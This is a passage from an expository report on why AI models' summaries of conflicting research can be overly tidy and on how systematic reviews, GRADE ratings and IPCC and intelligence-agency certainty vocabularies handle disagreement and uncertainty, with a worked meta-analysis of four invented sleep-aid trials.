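Raters may also favour whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether people found an answer more helpful when a base model considered its wording more probable. They assumed that

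*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* ln π₀(*y*) + noise,

where *u*(*y*) is how useful the answer really is and *α* is the strength of the bias. They estimated *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero.

If two answers are equally useful, this bias raises the starting model's probabilities to the power *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β* and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. With *γ* = 4, the odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, or about 5, so it appears 84% of the time.

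The estimate may overstate the bias, because two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be the more typical. The mathematics also applies most directly to tasks such as joke-writing, where many answers are equally good. An account that reports a conflict in the evidence is better than one that hides it, but a rater who can't tell the difference may treat them as equal and would then prefer the more familiar one.

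### Less variety does not always mean more certainty

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu in which preference training reduced the variety in a model's responses, while training on example answers preserved it. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA.

Preference training is not the only possible cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained thousands of small models on samples from an artificial language, without any raters. Most of the models produced text that was less varied than the language, although those trained on the fewest samples could produce text that was more varied.

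A narrower range of answers leads to false coherence only if the typical answer is too tidy. If a question has one right answer, as most of those in TruthfulQA do, a model should give it every time. If the trials of a treatment disagree, a model that always said so would be right, even though its answers would have no variety. Varied answers can also be falsely coherent, since those of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts differed from run to run but could each be too definite.

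Models can often still give the other answers if someone asks for them. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several pieces of creative writing at once, with a probability for each, the results were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one piece at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well.

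### Starting with the conclusion

The first words of an answer may also commit a model to a tidy account, because everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. An answer that begins "The drug failed because" naturally continues with a reason, even if the trial did not test one, whereas one that begins "The trial did not show why the drug failed" can go on to list possibilities.

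Early commitment is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) mention "premature trajectory convergence" as one way generated text loses variety, but they study variety in general, not how models handle conflicting evidence. If early commitment were a major cause, models that reason at length before answering should do better, because they can consider the evidence before writing the first sentence of their answer. In MedEvidence, such models had no consistent advantage, which counts weakly against the idea. Researchers could test it directly by giving a model the same documents twice, starting its answer with a definite sentence one time and a cautious sentence the other, and comparing which findings the rest of each answer mentions.

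### Too little room

Short answers have to omit something, and qualifications are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. The requested format can matter a lot. In Östling and Kurfalı's experiment with invented singers, GPT-5.2 gave both names far more often when it did not have to answer with just a name.

But even then it usually left one out, so lack of space was not the only reason. Long answers also omit important findings, as o3-deep-research's did in SciConBench. And a summary can be short without overgeneralising, as the experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* show.

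None of these results shows that models drop qualifications before other details. To test this, researchers could mark the qualifications and other details in a set of articles, ask models for summaries of several lengths, and see which disappear first as the summaries get shorter.

### "Simplicity bias" in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many different functions fit the same training data. A network might learn a rule that depends on one feature of the input instead of several. This is different from favouring a simple account of the evidence, because the term describes the rule and not the text that the rule produces. For example, a network that answered "the evidence is mixed" to every question would be following a very simple rule.

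The two could be connected through the reward model. A reward model can learn to score an answer lower for saying "I'm not sure" more easily than it can learn when uncertainty is justified. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction reduced the penalty for hedges, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they studied already-trained reward models, so they could not show how the penalty arose.

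Models also don't seem to favour order or certainty in general. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looked at which options models favour in a series of choices. Gemini 3.1 consistently chose clean, regular patterns, but Claude 4.6 slightly preferred irregular ones. When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", models tended to choose "Maybe".

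### Which causes have experimental support?

Of the possible explanations, the penalty for hedges has the strongest support. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 found it in reward models and machine judges, although it was much weaker in some of the newer ones. The evidence that this penalty changes how the finished models write is older and less direct, and comes mainly from comparing base models with their preference-trained versions. There is also good evidence that raters favour typical text and that preference training reduces variety, but the claim that either makes accounts of messy evidence too tidy is conjecture. Experiments show that asking for a very short answer can make a model leave out a conflict in the evidence, but they don't show that models cut qualifications first.

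The other explanations are more speculative. People prefer simple explanations in some circumstances, and published research often overstates its results, but the studies described here do not show that models learn their false coherence from either. The idea that a model's opening words commit it to one account has the least evidence.

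## How do systematic reviews handle studies that disagree?

People who review research for a living are drawn to clean stories too, and many of the rules of a systematic review exist to stop them from writing one. Cochrane's handbook of these rules has a chapter on meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from two or more studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) opens with the heading "Do not start here!" It explains that many reviewers find it exciting when the combined result appears at the bottom of the chart, but that this result can be very misleading if they were careless about the earlier steps.

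### Before the arithmetic

Reviewers begin with a protocol, a plan that fixes the question, the kinds of study to include, the outcomes and the methods. Without one, they could try several definitions of "better sleep" and keep whichever gave the neatest answer.

A protocol also limits how reviewers explain disagreement. Any two studies differ in dozens of ways, such as the patients' ages or the dose, and some of those differences will match the results by chance. A reviewer who tests 12 independent explanations at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of finding at least one that looks significant, even if none of them is real. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks reviewers to name possible explanations in advance, ideally no more than three, and to predict the direction of each one's effect.

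Their example is a review of when people with both HIV and tuberculosis should start HIV drugs. The reviewers had reason to expect that starting early would be worse for patients with low counts of CD4 immune cells. If anything, the results leaned the other way, although chance could explain the difference (*P* = 0.12). A reviewer with no written prediction could have found a biological reason for the reversed pattern and presented the pattern as a discovery.

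Protocols are an imperfect safeguard. Deeks and colleagues concede that reviewers often know some of the trial results when they draft the protocol. They also allow reviewers to add an important analysis later, as long as the reviewers label it as an addition.

The next safeguard is a full search, because disappointing trials are less likely to reach a journal. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared as if they had been positive. Someone who read every published trial would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, while the FDA counted 38 out of 74. Searching only in English can also miss evidence. In a review of one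 class of drugs for chronic hives, 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese.

Reviewers then assess each study's risk of bias. They check, for example, whether patients and staff knew who was getting the real treatment, and how many patients dropped out. One review examined whether corticosteroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia. The estimated reduction was 4.4 days in six trials with a high risk of bias (359 patients in total) and one day in three trials with a low risk of bias (1,288 patients in total). The reviewers relied only on the low-risk trials. When high-risk and low-risk trials agree, Guyatt and colleagues recommend keeping them all, since a flaw in a trial's design may not have changed its result.

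Cochrane reviews list the excluded studies that readers might have expected to find, with the reason for each exclusion. Deeks and colleagues warn against removing a study because its result doesn't fit, since a reviewer can nearly always find something unusual about it afterwards. They suggest running the analysis with and without the outlier.

### Four trials of a sleep aid

In an invented example of studies that still disagree, four trials compare a sleep aid with a placebo and report how many extra minutes people slept each night. The standard error (SE) of each result measures how far chance typically moves it, and tends to be smaller in larger trials. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

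| Trial | Extra sleep (minutes) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 10.4 to 49.6 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.4 to 39.6 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −9.8 to 9.8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −5.8 to 13.8 |

The crudest way to summarize the studies is to count the significant results. The intervals for A and B exclude zero and those for C and D include it, so the count is tied at two each.

A common-effect average uses the numbers themselves. Each trial's result *y*ᵢ gets a weight *w*ᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², which gives precise trials more influence. The average and its standard error are

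*M* = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ and SE(*M*) = 1/√(Σ*w*ᵢ).

The weights here are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.10. The average is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.16)/0.10 = 6.6 minutes, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.8. The sleep aid now seems to work, though only slightly.

This interval is right only if all four trials are estimating the same true gain and differ by chance alone. To check, reviewers add up the weighted squared distances from the average:

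*Q* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *M*)².

With *k* trials and nothing but chance at work, *Q* should be about *k* − 1, which is 3 here. It is actually 9.28, and chance would produce a value that high only about 3% of the time. Reviewers often convert *Q* into *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity and not from chance:

*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q* = (9.28 − 3)/9.28 = 68%.

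If the formula gives a negative number, *I*² is zero. In Deeks and colleagues' rough guide, an *I*² of 50% to 90% may indicate substantial heterogeneity, but they warn against fixed cut-offs because *I*² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

A random-effects average allows the true gain to differ from trial to trial, perhaps because the patients or the doses differed. It requires an estimate of *τ*², the variance of the true gains. The oldest common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, calculates it from the part of *Q* that chance does not explain:

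*τ*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ) = 6.28/0.066 = 95.2.

The standard deviation of the true gains, *τ*, is therefore about 9.8 minutes. Each trial gets a new weight, 1/(SEᵢ² + *τ*²), and the average becomes 10.8 minutes, with an interval from −1.2 to 22.7. The estimated benefit is larger than before but no longer statistically significant.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average gain, and many readers mistake it for the range of gains they could expect in different places. A prediction interval estimates the range for the true gain in a new, similar setting:

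*M* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE(*M*)²).

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer trials, because *τ*² is then harder to estimate. With *k* − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom, *t* is 4.30, and the interval runs from about −39 to 60 minutes.

The interval is so wide mainly because four trials provide very little information about how much the effect varies, so it isn't good reason to conclude that the sleep aid might reduce people's sleep by 39 minutes. The current Cochrane formula uses *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a narrower interval of −26 to 47. One setting in Cochrane's software uses a multiplier of 1.96, which gives −12 to 33. Deeks and colleagues encourage reviewers to use prediction intervals when they have a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, and no clear sign that small studies found different effects from large ones.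 The sleep aid example meets neither condition.

### Why the averages differ

The two averages differ because the small trials found the large effects. Adding 95.2 to every trial's variance makes the trials more alike, so the small ones gain influence:

| Trials | Share of the common-effect average | Share of the random-effects average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (small) | 20% | 38% |
| C and D (large) | 80% | 62% |

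Pooling the small and large trials separately gives a gain of 25 minutes (11 to 39) for the small trials and 2 minutes (−5 to 9) for the large ones. Results within each group agree well. The difference between the groups accounts for 8.46 of the 9.28 points in *Q*, which is nearly all the heterogeneity.

Guyatt, Wang and colleagues list three possible reasons for such a pattern. Other small trials may have found no effect and remained unpublished, or the small trials may have been more biased in favour of the treatment. In both cases, the larger trials are the better guide. But researchers in small trials may have delivered the treatment more carefully, for instance by checking that people took the pill at the right time. Then the 25 minutes could be real for people who use the sleep aid properly.

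Reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot has a gap on one side. Judging such a gap reliably takes about ten studies, so four trials cannot show which explanation is right. Patterns are also easy to notice after seeing the results, and Deeks and colleagues would treat one found that way as an idea for further research.

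Neither average works well as the main result. The 6.6-minute average may not describe any real group of people, since it is well above the results of the large trials and well below those of the small ones. The 10.8-minute average depends more on the small trials, which are more likely to be misleading. Deeks and colleagues suggest that reviewers in this situation present both averages or neither, or repeat the analysis without the small trials.

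### Why counting significant results misleads

Another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), calls vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". This kind of vote counting ignores the size of each effect and gives a trial of 40 people the same weight as a trial of 4,000. It also counts every non-significant result as a vote against the treatment, although trial D's result is compatible with a gain of almost 14 minutes.

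Vote counting can become less accurate as trials accumulate, even though an average of the same trials becomes more precise. Suppose a treatment works, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30% chance of finding a significant benefit. The chance that most of the trials find one is 16% with five trials and 2% with 20. A vote count of the streptokinase trials would have gone wrong in this way.

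An assistant that writes "two studies found a benefit and two did not" is counting votes. The sentence is accurate, but it omits the most useful fact, that the two more precise trials found little or no benefit. Many readers would still take it as an honest report of mixed evidence.

### When reviewers decide not to pool

Reviewers do not have to calculate an average. Some studies may not report the necessary numbers, or the studies may be too different for an average to mean anything. Whether they are too different depends on the question. Deeks and colleagues answer the old complaint that meta-analysis combines apples and oranges by saying that this is reasonable if the question is about fruit. An average over trials of several sleeping pills could show whether such pills help in general, but it would not help someone choose between two of them.

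For reviews that do not pool, Campbell, McKenzie, Sowden and colleagues (2020) wrote a reporting guideline called SWiM, short for "synthesis without meta-analysis". Campbell and colleagues mention three alternatives to pooling, and each would give a limited answer about the sleep aid:

- **Summarising the estimates.** The gains range from 0 to 30 minutes, with a median of 12. This shows the spread but gives all four trials equal weight.
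- **Counting directions.** Three trials favour the sleep aid and one found no difference at all. Unlike a count of significant results, this does not penalise small trials for being imprecise, but it reveals nothing about the size of the benefit.
- **Combining *P* values.** This tests whether the sleep aid had an effect in at least one trial. It cannot show how large the effect was or how many people it would help.

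Reviewers who synthesise studies without meta-analysis often fail to report their methods, which makes their conclusions hard to trust. The SWiM checklist has nine reporting items, which include the reasons for grouping the studies as they were and any changes to those groups since the protocol. These items matter for AI assistants because most of their answers are also syntheses without meta-analysis. A writer who summarises ten studies in prose can choose which to mention first and which to describe as "promising", and the reader has no formula to check.

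### Rating certainty with GRADE

Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to judge whether the trials were well run and whether any are missing, which an average and its interval do not show. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from other studies usually starts at low because the people who chose a treatment may have differed from those who did not.

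Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. In low-risk travellers, the stockings cut the rate of symptomless blood clots from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the certainty was high. They also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, a large difference, but the certainty was low because nobody had validated the scale and the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn stockings.

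Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. They usually lower it by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

Reviewers can also raise the certainty of evidence, mainly for studies that were not randomised. One reason is a large effect. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues would raise the certainty of that evidence by one level, because hidden differences between the families are unlikely to explain such a large effect. Another reason is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment produces a larger effect. The third is that any likely bias would have hidden the effect, for instance when sicker patients received the treatment and still did better.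 Core GRADE, a simplified version of the GRADE system published in 2025, keeps only the first two reasons.

### Rating the sleep aid

Reviewers must first decide which claim they are rating their certainty in. The two main choices in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) are that the treatment has any effect at all and that its effect is large enough to matter to patients. Suppose patients would consider ten extra minutes of sleep worthwhile. The random-effects average of 10.8 minutes is just above that threshold, so the reviewers rate their certainty that the sleep aid has an important benefit.

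| Reason to downgrade | What reviewers ask | Judgement on the sleep aid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way researchers ran the trials have distorted the results? | Suppose that all four were well run. No change. |
| Inconsistency | Do the results differ without a convincing explanation? | Two are above ten minutes and two below, their intervals overlap little, and nobody predicted why. Down one level. |
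| Indirectness | Did the trials study the people, treatments and outcomes in question? | Suppose that they did. No change. |
| Imprecision | Does the interval cross the threshold? | It runs from −1.2 to 22.7, which includes ten. Down one level. |
| Publication bias | Are studies probably missing? | The small trials look suspicious, but there are too few trials to test this. No change, with a note. |

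The certainty is therefore low, but other reviewers could reasonably rate it very low. They might think the pattern in the small trials is enough to suspect publication bias. Or they might use another method that Deeks and colleagues describe, which allows for uncertainty about *τ*² and widens the interval for the average to between −11 and 32 minutes. That interval includes both an important benefit and an important loss of sleep, and Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues usually lower the rating by two levels in such cases.

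The choice of average can reverse the summary. The common-effect average of 6.6 minutes is below the ten-minute threshold, so reviewers who used it would rate their certainty that the sleep aid has little or no important benefit. That rating would again be low, because the interval, 0.4 to 12.8, still includes ten and the trials still disagree. In GRADE's standard wording, these reviewers would write that the sleep aid may have little to no benefit, while a team that used the other average would write that it may have an important benefit. Readers who saw only one of these sentences would not realise how close the two teams were.

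The threshold also affects whether studies count as inconsistent. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues describe 13 trials of injecting painkillers around the knee after a knee replacement. Although *I*² was very high, at 95%, 12 of the trials favoured the injections, so the evidence that they reduce pain at all was consistent. Only eight trials found a reduction of at least ten points on a 100-point scale, so the evidence that they reduce pain enough to matter was inconsistent. An assistant that reported only the 95% would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the injections help at all.

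### Is GRADE a measurement or a judgement?

One criticism of GRADE is that different raters reach different answers. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging bias in randomised trials. Review teams also differ on how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe one team that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven possible flaws, and a third that required three out of eight. A study with two flaws could therefore be rated high-risk in one review but not in another. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they doubt that anyone can settle the matter, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

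Critics also object that GRADE presents judgement as if it were procedure. Words such as "moderate" and the rows of symbols beside them look like an instrument's output, but the sleep aid's rating depended on choosing a ten-minute threshold and one of several reasonable intervals. Schünemann and colleagues reply that GRADE does involve judgement, but within "a transparent structure". Ideally, two people rate the evidence independently, then agree on a rating and explain in footnotes any decision to lower it.

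This transparency is a good answer to the charge that the ratings are arbitrary, because a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and see whether the rating changes. But it doesn't make the raters agree, just as the analysts of the football data disagreed even though they could defend their choices. It also doesn't help people who see the word "low" without the footnotes, as they might in a chatbot's answer.

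One reader of Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), *Why Core GRADE is needed*, also complained to the journal that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. Anyone who applied the system properly would lower the rating of such studies, so the complaint is mainly about its users, though frequent misuse may mean that the system is too hard to use. Guyatt acknowledges that 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised, and Core GRADE is meant to fix this. Simpler rules may help raters agree more closely, but testing this would require comparing their ratings.

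### What an assistant can do in minutes

Reviewers already use AI, and the organisations that publish reviews have begun to set conditions for it. The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which Cochrane helps to lead. It became a collection of three papers in June 2025, and in November 2025 Cochrane and three other organisations published a joint statement supporting it. According to the summary on UBC Wiki, reviewers may use AI if they show that it does not compromise the rigour of their work. Humans should oversee it, and reviewers should report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane adds that reviewers remain responsible for the result.

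These rules are for people who publish reviews. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sleep aid at midnight has no reviewer to oversee the answer, and probably won't wait for one. But an assistant can still adopt part of each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Possible within minutes | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Write down the question, the outcome and the rules for including studies before searching, and show them to the user | Prove that the model had not already learned the results in training |
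| Full search | Search several databases and trial registries, in more than one language | Read every article behind a paywall, or obtain results that a company never released |
| Risk of bias | Check each report for blinding, dropouts and a change of main outcome | Ask the researchers what they did when the report doesn't say |
| Record of exclusions | List the studies it found but did not use, with reasons | List the studies that its search tool never returned |
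| Pooling | Calculate both averages and show every trial's result | Settle by calculation whether the trials are similar enough to combine |
| GRADE | Give a reason for each change of level | Provide two independent people who answer for the rating |

The arithmetic is the easiest part for an assistant to adopt. An assistant that can run code could calculate every figure for the sleep aid in seconds. It would need only a few more sentences to give both averages and point out that the small trials found the large effects.

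Independent rating is much harder to imitate. An assistant could run the same model twice and compare the ratings, and disagreement would be a useful warning, as when Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Agreement would mean less, because two runs of a model share its training and may make the same mistake for the same reason. Two different models may also share some training data.

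A model can also follow a procedure badly. When Polzak and colleagues told models to grade each study by its type before answering, several of the best models became less accurate. A model might fill in all five rows of the GRADE table with plausible sentences and still miss that a trial had lost half its patients. Developers would need to compare a model's ratings with those of experienced reviewers before relying on them, and a user should treat an assistant's rating as provisional.

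Lack of time is not a good reason to leave out the rating. Rapid reviews shorten some steps of a systematic review to get an answer sooner. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024), writing for Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, still recommend using GRADE in full.

If a good systematic review already exists, the assistant can benefit from all these safeguards by reporting the review's conclusion. It must report the certainty rating with the conclusion, which some of the agents in Jung and colleagues' study failed to do. It should also check when the reviewers searched for studies, because newer trials may have changed the conclusion, and whether they asked the same question as the user.

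## How should certainty be worded, and what do readers make of it?

Reviewers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have each agreed on a fixed set of words for stating how certain they are, and an assistant could borrow any of these sets. But the same word can mean different things in different sets, and readers may give it yet another meaning.

### GRADE's standard sentences

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, drew up standard sentences for reporting what a review found. Each sentence combines the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence. For a treatment X that might prevent falls, they include these:

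| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction in falls | X reduces falls slightly | X results in little to no difference in falls |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction in falls | X probably reduces falls slightly | X probably results in little to no difference in falls |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction in falls | X may reduce falls slightly | X may result in little to no difference in falls |

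When certainty is very low, reviewers can use the same sentence whatever the size of the effect: "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls." They can also state the direction of the effect and add that the evidence is very uncertain.

Reporting a result without its certainty, or the certainty without the result, can mislead readers. One review found that waiving surgical fees nearly doubled the uptake of cataract surgery, but the certainty of the evidence was low. Readers told only that "waiving fees increases uptake" wouldn't know that the evidence is weak, and "there is limited evidence on waiving fees" wouldn't tell them what the review found.

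Reviewers judge the size of the effect from the best estimate, not from the confidence interval. In one of Santesso and colleagues' examples, a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. A difference of one point matters to patients, so the standard wording is that the treatment "may increase quality of life". This rule guards against the error that Altman and Bland described, reporting no effect because the interval includes zero. But a small change in the estimate can reverse the wording, as the choice of average did for the sleep aid.

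Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people about the wording and analysed the answers of the 91 who were not working on the project. Respondents objected to "we are uncertain" and preferred to say that the evidence is uncertain. This matters even more for an assistant, because "I'm uncertain" could mean only that the model failed to recall the answer. Half of the respondents rejected "appears" for low-certainty evidence, and some thought it sounded supernatural. The final list included "suggests", although 57% rejected it, and "may", although some complained that it could mean "may or may not". Most respondents were specialists in review methods, so their approval doesn't show that patients understand the sentences.

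### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define both. US intelligence agencies also separate the two, under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also known as ICD 203. Their words for probability look similar but cover different ranges:

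| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

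An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. GRADE allows "likely" as an alternative to "probably", but uses it to mean that the evidence has moderate certainty. An assistant that drew on an IPCC chapter and a Cochrane review could use "likely" for both a probability and the certainty of evidence in the same paragraph, and the reader couldn't tell which was meant.

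The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, to describe the strength of the evidence. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability.

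Likelihood and strength of evidence need separate words because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and centuries of experience support that figure. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but would change the figure on learning that one has injured a wrist. A reader who hears only "50%" cannot tell whether finding out more would be worthwhile. For this reason, IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

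Good evidence can also indicate that an outcome is very unlikely, as it did for blood clots in the review of compression stockings. If an assistant said only "clots are very unlikely", the reader would not know how good the evidence was.

The two scales are still related. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) calls them "separate but not separable" and gives two invented forecasts. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that confidence in this judgement is moderate. Writing that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low makes no sense, because near-certainty requires strong evidence. The IPCC largely avoids such combinations by expecting authors to have high or very high confidence before they give a probability.

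Intelligence analysts have found the distinction between probability and confidence hard to use. Reports that put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence confused officials, and ODNI now forbids this. According to NIU, agencies still define confidence differently, and most reports seem to use "moderate". NIU considers replacing the levels. An assistant could avoid much of this trouble by describing the evidence instead of labelling it, as in "The chance is about 60%. That figure comes from one small trial."

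### What readers take the words to mean

A fixed vocabulary works only if readers know the definitions or already use the words the same way. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

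Of the 65 people who saw no definitions, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's, and 8% did so for "likely". Among another 67 people, who could open a table of definitions at any time, the figures were still only 6% and 16%. The test is strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would count as only partly right. But people's best estimates also fell outside the official ranges very often, and the errors were towards the middle of the scale.

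Three of the sentences contained confusing double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been", because Budescu and colleagues had rewritten several sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives do not explain the result.

Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples from 24 countries. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped in all the samples. According to FERN's *Climate change report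 undercut by cloudy language*, this raised the share of people who read the terms as intended from 27% to 40%.

Most readers still get the terms wrong, perhaps because the definitions clash with everyday usage. Budescu recommends always printing the ranges next to the words and also changing the ranges, so that "likely" might mean 60% to 85%. A team including Budescu fitted new ranges to Americans' everyday use of the terms. About 40% of Australian and British participants' readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

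Some words may be too ambiguous to be useful for expressing certainty. An old CIA article reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean but not on "possible". An assistant that writes "it is possible that the drug helps" tells the reader almost nothing about how likely that is.

### Sentences with no qualifier

Many statements about research contain no word for certainty. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a claim about a whole category without words such as "some" or "most". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpret such sentences. Laypeople rated the findings as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

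A scientist who writes a generic may therefore wrongly expect readers to infer its limits. The models' ratings suggest that an assistant may also read "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in an abstract, treat it as true of everyone, and summarise it in equally broad terms. Peters and colleagues raise this concern too, although a model's high rating for a sentence doesn't show that its summary would be misleading.

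Using the past tense may not help much. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that people rated generic health headlines as slightly more important and more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", but rated generic and past-tense headlines about the same. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted a change from past to present tense as a broader claim, but many readers may not notice the difference. If so, telling an assistant to say who took part in the study should help more than telling it to keep the past tense.

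GRADE's sentence for high-certainty evidence, "X reduces falls", is also a generic, because it doesn't specify a population. It conveys the certainty correctly, but if all the trials were in nursing homes, a 40-year-old reader could mistakenly apply it to herself.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists, officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

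In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

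Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the four online experiments. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

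If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague statement did. For the range, the figure is about 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. Giving a range alongside the estimate led to a small loss of trust that was significant only in the combined analysis, not in any of the four experiments alone.

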